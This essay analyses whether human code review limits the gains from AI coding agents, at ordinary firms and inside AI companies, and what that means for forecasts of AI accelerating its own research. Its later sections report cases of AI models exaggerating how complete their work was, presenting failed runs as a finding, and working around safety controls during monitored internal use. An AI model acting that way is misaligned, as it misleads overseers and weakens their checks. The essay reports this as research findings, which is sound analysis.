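Coverage of the research by Demirer and colleagues had the same weakness. IT Brew wrote that AI tools were not leading to more finished software, but a few lines later it reported the 20% rise in releases with interactive agents, an increase most firms would welcome.

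The November version, with its higher estimate of 13.7%, seems to have attracted much less attention. Many people who read about the study in October probably still believe that agents don't increase the amount of work firms finish.

### Woodruff's correction

Woodruff is the clearest example of a commentator changing his mind. On Wednesday, November 18, he published an essay arguing that developers now produce code faster than they can read it. When output triples, he wrote, review "either becomes the whole job or becomes a rubber stamp", and he claimed that most teams end up with the rubber stamp. He also offered to debate anyone who disagreed. He read the November version of the study the next day, and on Friday he withdrew the claim about most teams.

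He had earlier described code review as a failing safeguard, based on teams he had seen and studies by software vendors. The Harvard data covered far more developers and showed reviewers taking longer and commenting more. He now describes review as a safeguard that works under a heavy load.

He was right to withdraw the claim for firms like these. A longer wait alone would not have been enough evidence, because a pull request can sit in a queue for three days and then get a ten-second glance. The increase in comments is stronger evidence. But the average may include a minority of firms that approve everything, and a large share of agents' pull requests in public projects have no record of human review, which suggests that his old claim still holds in some places.

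His new claim may go too far in the other direction. He attributes the gap between the rise in pull requests and the rise in finished software to reviewers catching bad changes and sending them back. That probably explains some of the gap. But developers may also submit two pull requests for an issue that used to need one, and good changes can wait for review as long as bad ones. The gap is similar on GitHub, where many projects have no second reviewer, which also suggests other causes.

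Woodruff advises protecting reviewers by sending them less to review. Under his "Half Rule", developers generate half as much code, keep each change below a size limit and check their own generated code before asking a colleague to. If pull requests fell in proportion to code, halving them would leave the firms in the study with about 32% fewer than before they adopted agents, which would defeat the purpose of adopting them. The size limit might not help much either, since pull requests at these firms had not grown significantly in size in August. Checking one's own code first looks more promising because it could reduce the number of changes that reviewers send back.

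### What other engineers argue

Engineers were debating the review bottleneck well before October, so most of their arguments concern the general problem, not the Harvard numbers.

Some commentators want to limit what reaches reviewers. In *The Final Bottleneck*, a post from February 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher argues that when one step becomes much faster, a project has to restrict what enters the process. His example is the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. This suits a project that strangers can flood with code, but it is less useful to a company, which has already decided to trust its developers by hiring them.

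Others would rather reduce code review. They argue that firms review code carefully because mistakes used to take a long time to fix, and that if an agent can replace a bad change within an hour, a firm can merge first and repair later. This is a good argument for an internal page that three people use, but it fails for a shop's checkout, because replacing the code doesn't refund customers the shop charged twice.

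A more sceptical group doubts that agents help teams much. The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter reports a warning from Dax Raad, the creator of OpenCode, that agents lower the standard of what teams ship, discourage them from cleaning up old code and don't make them faster. Raad has little to gain from this view, since OpenCode is a coding agent. The chief technology officer of Sentry, which sells error-tracking software, thinks agents make it easier to start a project but leave it with bloated code that slows everyone down later. Law (2026), in *Why coding agents aren’t delivering the promised gains for engineering*, similarly blames the difficulty of understanding and fixing AI-written code.

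The November estimate is some evidence against Raad's claim about speed, since firms with agents probably finished more work. It can't settle the claim about later slowdowns, which may appear only after the period the data cover.

### Economists, AI companies and vendors

Published criticism of the method is scarce. Unlike most October coverage, Pipeline Mag points out that the data are observational and that stricter approval rules might explain part of the slowdown. No economist seems to have published a detailed reply.

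The lack of published objections is partly because economists usually comment on a working paper in private first. Chen and Stratton thank David Autor, Charles Jones and many other economists for feedback, and they presented the work at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Google, among other places. Some of those comments may have shaped the November revision, but they are not public. The study is also Chen's job market paper, the main research a new economist presents when applying for posts, so hiring committees will have reason to question it closely. Until more of that discussion is published, the lack of objections is only weak evidence that economists accept the findings.

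No AI company seems to have answered the study directly either, but Anthropic described a similar bottleneck internally. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, concluded that human attention limits what the company gets from its agents. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at the company came from agents waiting for a person. Anthropic published its paper on October 16, four days after the first press reports on the Harvard study, so it was probably not responding to them.

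Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, agrees that people are the bottleneck but objects that the paper never discusses whether it matters to the business how busy the agents are. An agent that waits overnight for an answer may do the company very little harm, while a finished feature that waits a week for approval can do a good deal more. The share of time agents spend waiting doesn't distinguish between these delays.

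Sellers of development tools mostly welcomed the idea of a bottleneck after coding. IT Brew asked two of them about the research by Demirer and colleagues. Greg Jennings, a vice president at the software company Anaconda, said that faster coding does not speed up testing, validation and review. Manav Khurana of GitLab recommended that firms invest in AI infrastructure for those later steps, many of which GitLab's platform covers. In GitLab's own survey of 1,528 software professionals, 85% thought AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. The vendors may well be right, but their agreement adds little evidence because the idea helps them sell their products.

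### How firms changed their reviews

No firm seems to have said publicly that it changed its review process because of the Harvard study. Most of the changes firms have described started earlier, when their own review queues grew.

The number of open pull requests on one project at &above, an AI company, rose from three or four at a time to more than 20. Josh King, the company's chief technology officer, told LeadDev in June that review now takes up about half of a developer's job, close to the roughly equal split that Chen and Stratton's estimates imply. The company responded by overhauling how it tests and evaluates code. Many firms also turned to AI reviewers. GitHub's has handled more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, according to Osmani.

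At the same time, some large companies were encouraging behavior that lengthens review queues. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Meta and Uber track how much their engineers use AI and consider it in performance reviews. This gives engineers a reason to generate more code whether or not anyone has time to review it.

Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* describes a team that deliberately kept its slow reviews. The team was building a version of Honeycomb's software for monitoring live systems that customers can run privately. Faced with a constant stream of AI-written changes, its members put more effort into review instead of trying to speed it up. The post says they delivered as quickly as before, shared more knowledge and came to feel jointly responsible for the whole system. One team's account of its own success is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. If five people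 have reviewed the payment code, for example, the next change to it doesn't have to wait for one of two experts.

In October 2025 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code team, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public (2025) that every line of code needed a review. The volume of code has since grown, and O'Reilly reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing about three times as much as a year earlier. One of them had set up a scheduled task in which Claude looks for user feedback that nobody has answered within 24 hours and opens a pull request to deal with it, so the work reaches review without any person having decided to start it.

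By October 2026 Claude was writing about 90% of the Claude Code team's code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the team says nobody there keeps a complete mental picture of the codebase. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably with AI both writing and reviewing the code. At a company that works like this, the number of comments or review rounds is a very poor measure of how much work people do.

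InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team now reviews changes. Automated checks and AI reviewers examine the changes, and a change's risk determines whether a person must approve it. The aim is to save people's time without causing more outages or breaking existing features. Hardly anyone ever understood all of a large program, so lacking a complete picture is less worrying than having nobody who understands a particular part when it fails.

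### Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on November 23, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies reported few layoffs but less hiring, and they often got the most value from AI when they reorganised roles and workplaces around it. Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers chose companies for their variety, from start-ups and hedge funds to trucking firms. The results can show what kinds of change are happening, but not how common they are across the economy. All the companies were Anthropic customers, so firms that tried AI and gave it up are probably missing.

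According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), some employees complained of "Claude grenades". A colleague who uses AI heavily might send the IT team seven pages of generated instructions that take seconds to send and much longer to understand. As in code review, the sender looks more productive while the recipients lose working time.

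Some employees also hide the time AI saves them. One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much they were saving because they wanted to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs. If many developers did this, a firm could buy agents and see no change in its output or staff numbers. But this can't be the main explanation at the Harvard firms, because developers there visibly wrote more code.

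About two thirds of the companies said they had reduced hiring because of AI. This can be true even though Chen and Stratton found no measurable change in employment. A firm that grew by 5% in a year instead of 8% would have 2.8% fewer employees than otherwise, and the August estimates could not rule out a fall that small. Nine companies had also cut outsourced work, including software development. Contractors usually name their agency as their employer on LinkedIn, so Chen and Stratton's measure of total employment would miss most of those cuts.

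Some law firms in the interviews use slow review to develop junior lawyers' judgment. AI can now draft some legal documents that juniors used to write, so the firms have juniors review the AI's draft with a senior lawyer. A software firm could do the same by pairing a new developer with one of its two payment experts. Reviews would probably take longer for a while, but the firm would eventually have a third person who could approve the changes.

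## What limits the pace of research inside AI companies

The Harvard study covers firms that write ordinary software, so it doesn't directly show whether slow review would hold back AI research. AI companies go through many of the same steps, but different things are scarce at each step.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a model learns more if its training texts go from easy to hard instead of in random order. She has to decide whether the idea is worth testing, write a program that sorts the texts, train small models on sorted and unsorted data, and interpret any difference in the results. If sorting seems to help, the company may use it in its next large training run.

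### Choosing an idea

Judgement is scarce at this step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that staff who work with capable models come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. The online shop also gets more feature requests than it can build, but its product manager can ask customers what they want. Nobody can tell the researcher in advance whether sorted texts will help, so she relies on her experience of what has worked.

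Anthropic tested its models for this kind of judgement using 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Given the work up to that point, each model proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, with access to how the session ended, then compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. The proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was rated better 51% of the time, and the one from Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time.

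These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A researcher doesn't know whether her own choice is good or bad, so she can't take a model's advice only when she is about to choose badly.

Models do much better once people have defined the problem. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the question and designed the scoring, and the agents'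 method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

### Writing the code

Engineering time used to be scarce here, and AI has eased this shortage more than any other. The researcher's sorting program needs little review, since she may throw it away after two runs. A computer can also score the result by testing whether a model trained on the sorted texts predicts unseen text better. The saved-card change needs more review, and a computer can't score its result.

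AI companies also use their strongest models before anyone else. The Harvard estimates average over many months of weaker agents, so they probably understate how much faster coding has become inside these companies.

Anthropic regularly tests its models on a small version of research coding. Each model gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so nobody should expect real training to speed up 52-fold.

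### Running the experiment

Computing power is scarce inside AI companies. Testing an idea takes many expensive chips for hours or days, even with small models, and a researcher's colleagues want the same chips, whereas an online shop can test a change in minutes on a cheap server.

Suppose her team has enough chips for 20 experiments a week and used to prepare 15. With agents, it prepares 45. It can still run only 20, a third more than before, so the other 25 wait or never run. The team can gain more than a third if it picks the best 20 of the 45, but that again depends on judgement.

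Faster coding can partly relieve the shortage of chips. If an agent makes the team's training program twice as fast, the same chips can run 40 experiments a week instead of 20. At the online shop, by contrast, an agent that writes more code doesn't give the reviewers more time.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving his own view, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the combined effect:

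AI R&D speedup = (researchers' speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

If researchers get twice as much done with the same chips, research advances about 1.5 times as fast, and if they get ten times as much done, about 3.5 times as fast. Unlike the pass-through formula with a low σ, this formula puts no ceiling on the pace of research, but each further gain in researchers' speed adds less. The exponents are estimates, and nobody has measured them well.

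### Interpreting the result

Interpreting the result takes judgement and careful checking. Suppose the model trained on sorted texts scores 1% better. The improvement may come from luck, or from the researcher's program accidentally dropping some bad texts, rather than from the order. It may also disappear in larger models. A wrong conclusion from an experiment may go unnoticed for months, whereas customers complain when the shop's checkout fails.

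When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of its leaders called it the automated research intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers. Tests by Epoch AI suggest that the model needs supervision, as an intern would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning a research project, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these standards on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that depended on judgement.

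In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A supervisor who read only the summary might have believed it. To catch the mistake, she would have had to look at the runs themselves, which takes much longer.

Hong and colleagues found that the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included too much information to get the message across, while an Epoch designer made a simple chart. When Hong tested six newer models in November, none met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

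Epoch studies AI but doesn't train leading models, so its tasks are only partly like the researcher's. But Anthropic sees similar weaknesses in its own research. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model with different safeguards) lists problems that staff met in daily use. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, and failed to verify important claims. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Its early results from a new test called InnovationEval suggest that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

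A model's work can save time even when it is rejected, as long as the researcher can quickly find the faulty parts. If the model does four fifths of an analysis well but she has to repeat the whole analysis to find the faulty fifth, she saves almost no time. Epoch no longer needs to check basic charts much, because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch therefore removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

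### Adding the result to a large training run

If sorting still looks promising, the researcher's throwaway program becomes shared code, and checking it becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each, which costs $2.4 million a day. A bug that ruins the run and goes unnoticed for five days wastes $12 million. If reviewers catch one such bug in every hundred changes, review saves an average of $120,000 per change, so it makes sense to spend days reviewing each one.

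Large training runs are also rare. The shop can release the saved-card feature on any day, but an idea that misses one run may have to wait months for the next. An agent that finishes the sorting program a week earlier makes no difference to the next model if the program would have been ready in time for the run anyway.

Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic too as its staff produced more code. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People or other checks would still have had to catch the other two thirds, and the estimate covers a product rather than model training.

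AI can also limit the damage from mistakes in shared code by making them faster to fix. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and a brief description of the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the cause, an obscure debugging option, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. But a bug that makes a model slightly worse is harder to notice than a crash, and somebody has to suspect it before an agent can look for it.

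### METR's trials and later estimates

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects to measure how much AI speeds up individual developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

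The result of METR's first trial is out of date because the developers used much weaker AI tools than today's. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who contributed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both estimates are also consistent with a small slowdown.

Both estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because 30% to 50% of the developers kept tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 2 hours either way and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI cuts her total from 38 hours to 20, so she is 1.9 times as fast. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, METR measures no gain.

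METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory study, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain was substantially lower. The sessions cover only tasks where staff chose to use an agent, and they may have taken on some of those tasks only because the agent made them quick.

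In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers how much faster AI made them and, separately, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on which of three ways the question was asked. The gap makes sense if people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who gets an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has worked much faster, but the dashboard may hardly matter to her project.

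Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents answered ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### What Anthropic reports about its own speed

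In a 2025 Anthropic survey, 132 of its engineers and researchers estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 50% on average. In a March 2026 poll, 130 of its research staff gave a median estimate that they produced 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on its staff's survey answers. It reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was small and not detailed enough. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

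According to Anthropic's records, its typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Kwa estimated how much research output rises when researchers produce eight times as much code. His simplest model multiplies the increase in code, raised to the power of the share of time researchers used to spend coding, by the increase in their other work, raised to the power of the remaining share. If coding took half their time and their other work hasn't changed, they produce 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research.

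He then varied σ, here meaning how easily extra code makes up for too little of the other work. The result hardly changes:

| σ | How much faster coding must be to yield 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding afterwards | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

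The result is stable because researchers can shift their time between coding and other work. If σ is low, they soon have enough code and spend the saved hours on other work, so they would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster. Kwa finds the top row implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. That is well above the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, and would mean that the gains from faster coding level off later for research than for software in their model.

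But this argument assumes that useful code really increased eightfold. In METR's early trial, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same purpose. If that is also true at Anthropic, useful code rose about 4.4-fold. With σ at 0.25, coding would then have to be about 31 times as fast, compared with roughly 270 times for an eightfold increase. A 31-fold speedup is still large but no longer absurd, so the evidence against a low σ is weaker than it looks.

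Kwa adjusts for wordy code, barely useful code, and the likelihood that AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. His best guess is that coding agents alone let Anthropic's researchers produce about 2.5 times as much.

The GitHub results suggest that even this may be too high. Among the developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, interactive agents raised lines of code by a factor of 8.4, slightly more than at Anthropic, but releases by only 20%. Kwa's simplest model would have predicted 2.9 times the output. The comparison is a little unfair, since Anthropic counts only code that somebody approved and merged, while GitHub's figure includes a lot that was never merged. The same model does better on the Harvard firms, where it predicts 20% more output from 44% more lines. That is above the measured 13.7% but within the measurement's wide range of uncertainty. An eightfold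 increase in code can evidently accompany very different gains in finished work.

Even if Kwa is right about researchers, chips limit the overall pace. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers who produce 2.5 times as much make AI R&D about 1.7 times as fast. That would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. The fourfold gain from the staff poll would imply a speedup of 2.1 times, which is more than a doubling, so either the staff overestimated their output or the formula gives too much weight to it.

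Anthropic's finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company says its indicators lag and it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration. It also says it is less confident in its assessment than it used to be, partly because it sees early signs of acceleration. It describes its models as a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If progress gets harder as the easy ideas run out, AI may already be helping a great deal without speeding up the overall pace.

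Anthropic's combined score for its models across many tests also suggests that progress did not keep accelerating. Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend, but the models after it improved at about the old rate. Anthropic interprets this as a single jump. If faster research had begun to produce better models, which then made research faster still, the gap above the old trend should have kept growing, but a few months may be too short to see that.

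Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed many of its best indicators from the public version of its August risk report. METR had much greater access to the company's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it.

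### Review that exists for safety

AI companies also review finished models to check whether people can use them safely. OpenAI's November 2026 rules require a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These reviews slow work by design, and a company that removed them could speed up its research but would lose the protection they provide.

The stage between research and release matters because tests don't catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on difficult problems for a long time. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. If it had gone straight from testing to a public release, customers would have been the first to see these failures.

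Internal use of a new model carries its own risk because staff at AI companies use their newest models to build the next ones. A faulty model with access to a company's training code could introduce errors into its successor. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, apparently to finish the task a user had given it. At a company whose agents produce ten million responses a day, that rate could still mean several hundred cases daily.

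Safety work also uses computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new controls would add 20% to the computing needed during development and lengthen the time between releases. If this increase in computing applied to all of OpenAI's research, the same chips would do about a sixth less work, and by Greenblatt's formula research would advance about 8% more slowly.

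Some reviews do delay models. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the company's restructuring. Two requests are not many, but developers who know that a committee can hold up a release may also fix problems before it asks for a delay.

Pressure to cut these reviews will probably grow as AI speeds up everything else. Suppose a company takes 16 weeks to develop a model and 2 to review it, so the review takes 11% of the total time. If agents cut development to 8 weeks, the same review takes 20%, and managers looking for the bottleneck will notice it much more, although it protects against the same dangers as before.

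A company can shorten a safety review without weakening it by starting tests on early versions of a model, or by letting outside evaluators work while its own staff prepare the release. METR, for instance, had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 before release. AI can read far more records of a model's behaviour than people can and pick out the suspicious ones. But if the AI reviewer has the same blind spots as the model it checks, a faster review may miss the failures that matter most.

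## What the finding changes in forecasts of AI-driven acceleration

Any forecast of how much AI will speed up its own development depends on how much of the work people will still have to do, and for how long. Code review is part of that work. No forecaster seems to have applied the Harvard study to such a forecast, so one has to work out its effect from each forecast's assumptions.

### When AI will automate coding

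The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's December 2025 *AI Futures Model* put this milestone about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected smaller speedups while people still did some of the coding.

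*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) and the August forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) show that the dates have since moved closer again. The table gives the date by which each forecaster saw a 50% chance of an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
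| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August the group also tried a simpler method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling of the gain every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

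If slow review cancels half of today's gain, the uplift is 1.5 instead of 2. The gain then needs one more doubling to reach 19, which delays the date by only five months, to October 2028. Even an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, gives a date in spring 2030.

A step that never gets faster would matter far more. If people keep checking code by hand, and this used to take 10% of engineers' time, the uplift can't exceed 10x however fast the agents become, so it would never reach the forecast level. Uplift can reach 20x only if less than 5% of the original work stays with people at its old speed. The Harvard finding is therefore a better reason to doubt that the trend will continue than to dispute its starting point.

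The full AI Futures Model assumes that AI will eventually take over all coding. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default, according to METR (2026). A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but the setting ensures that AI can do every coding task at some attainable level of capability. The forecasters find it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important coding tasks. That is a reasonable claim about ability, but a company may keep human review long after AI can review code as well as people do, because nobody has yet shown that the AI is reliable or because an outside rule requires a human reviewer.

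The forecasters acknowledge that real AI research has more steps than their model includes. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a 25% chance that such steps would make it take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He also thought it plausible that coding uplift would slow down if models' technical skill grew faster than their "epistemics and alignment". This is close to the review problem, since an engineer who can't trust an agent's account of its work has to check the work.

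METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33. Its speedup follows Amdahl's law, so researchers work 10 times as fast at 90% automation and 100 times as fast at 99%. AI never does all of the work in this model, and the remaining share could well be human checking. METR also found that changing one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move that model's forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. A delay of a few months from slow review is small compared with that uncertainty.

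### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November the forecasters got a different kind of evidence from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

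This is more direct evidence about the pace of research than a count of merged code, because METR looked at the models the research produced. This is like counting resolved issues at the online shop instead of lines of code. If slow checking had offset nearly all of AI's help, the models would not have improved much faster.

But the estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR is somewhat independent of the companies it assesses. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work,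 although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that models' time horizon on easily verified software tasks is around 20 times as long as on METR's usual tasks. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, it is only a third to a half as long as on METR's. Together these figures imply that the time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily verified software tasks as on the companies' typical work. Progress on a benchmark made mostly of easily checked tasks could therefore speed up a lot while research that needs human judgement speeds up much less. Redwood's author nevertheless took the result as a reason to expect faster progress this year, since AI is turning out to be useful at a lower level of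 general ability.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if compute has kept to its old trend, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both experiments and researchers' labour. If the two are about equally important, the speedup in labour must be the square of the speedup in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so sustaining the new pace requires an even larger speedup in labour. Cotra puts it at roughly 10 times, but calls this estimate very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

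She stresses that such a speedup is equivalent to researchers doing everything 10 times as fast, including thinking and reading. Checking an agent's work is mostly thinking and reading. If more than a tenth of researchers' original work was checking that has not become faster, a tenfold speedup is impossible. Cotra's figure is also four times Kwa's best guess of 2.5, which he based on code merged in the second quarter of 2026. Newer models can explain some of the difference. The rest suggests that METR's estimate is too high, that Cotra's simple model exaggerates the labour required, or that Anthropic's researchers now do surprisingly little checking.

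Forecasters still reacted strongly to METR's result. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029.

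They reached the new date by several routes:

- Extending the recent trend in models' "research taste", their judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending a chart from Anthropic of how far it has automated different research tasks gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff report about their own speed gives mid-2028.
- The full AI Futures Model, restricted to simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

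The Harvard finding casts the most doubt on the method that extrapolates from staff reports, because people who write code faster may not notice how much of the gain is lost later. But that method already gives the latest date of the four, so trusting it less would, if anything, make the combined forecast earlier. The other three methods depend more on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own account of its automation, and slow review at ordinary firms is weak evidence about either.

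### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A company can speed up its research once without setting off a lasting acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even with no additional researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. For progress to keep accelerating, each turn of this loop has to return more than went into it.

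The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

With invented values of 2, 0.6 and 0.7, their product is 0.84 and the acceleration fades. If the middle value rises to 0.8, the product is 1.12 and progress keeps speeding up. Human checking mainly affects the middle value, because it limits how much research a better model can add.

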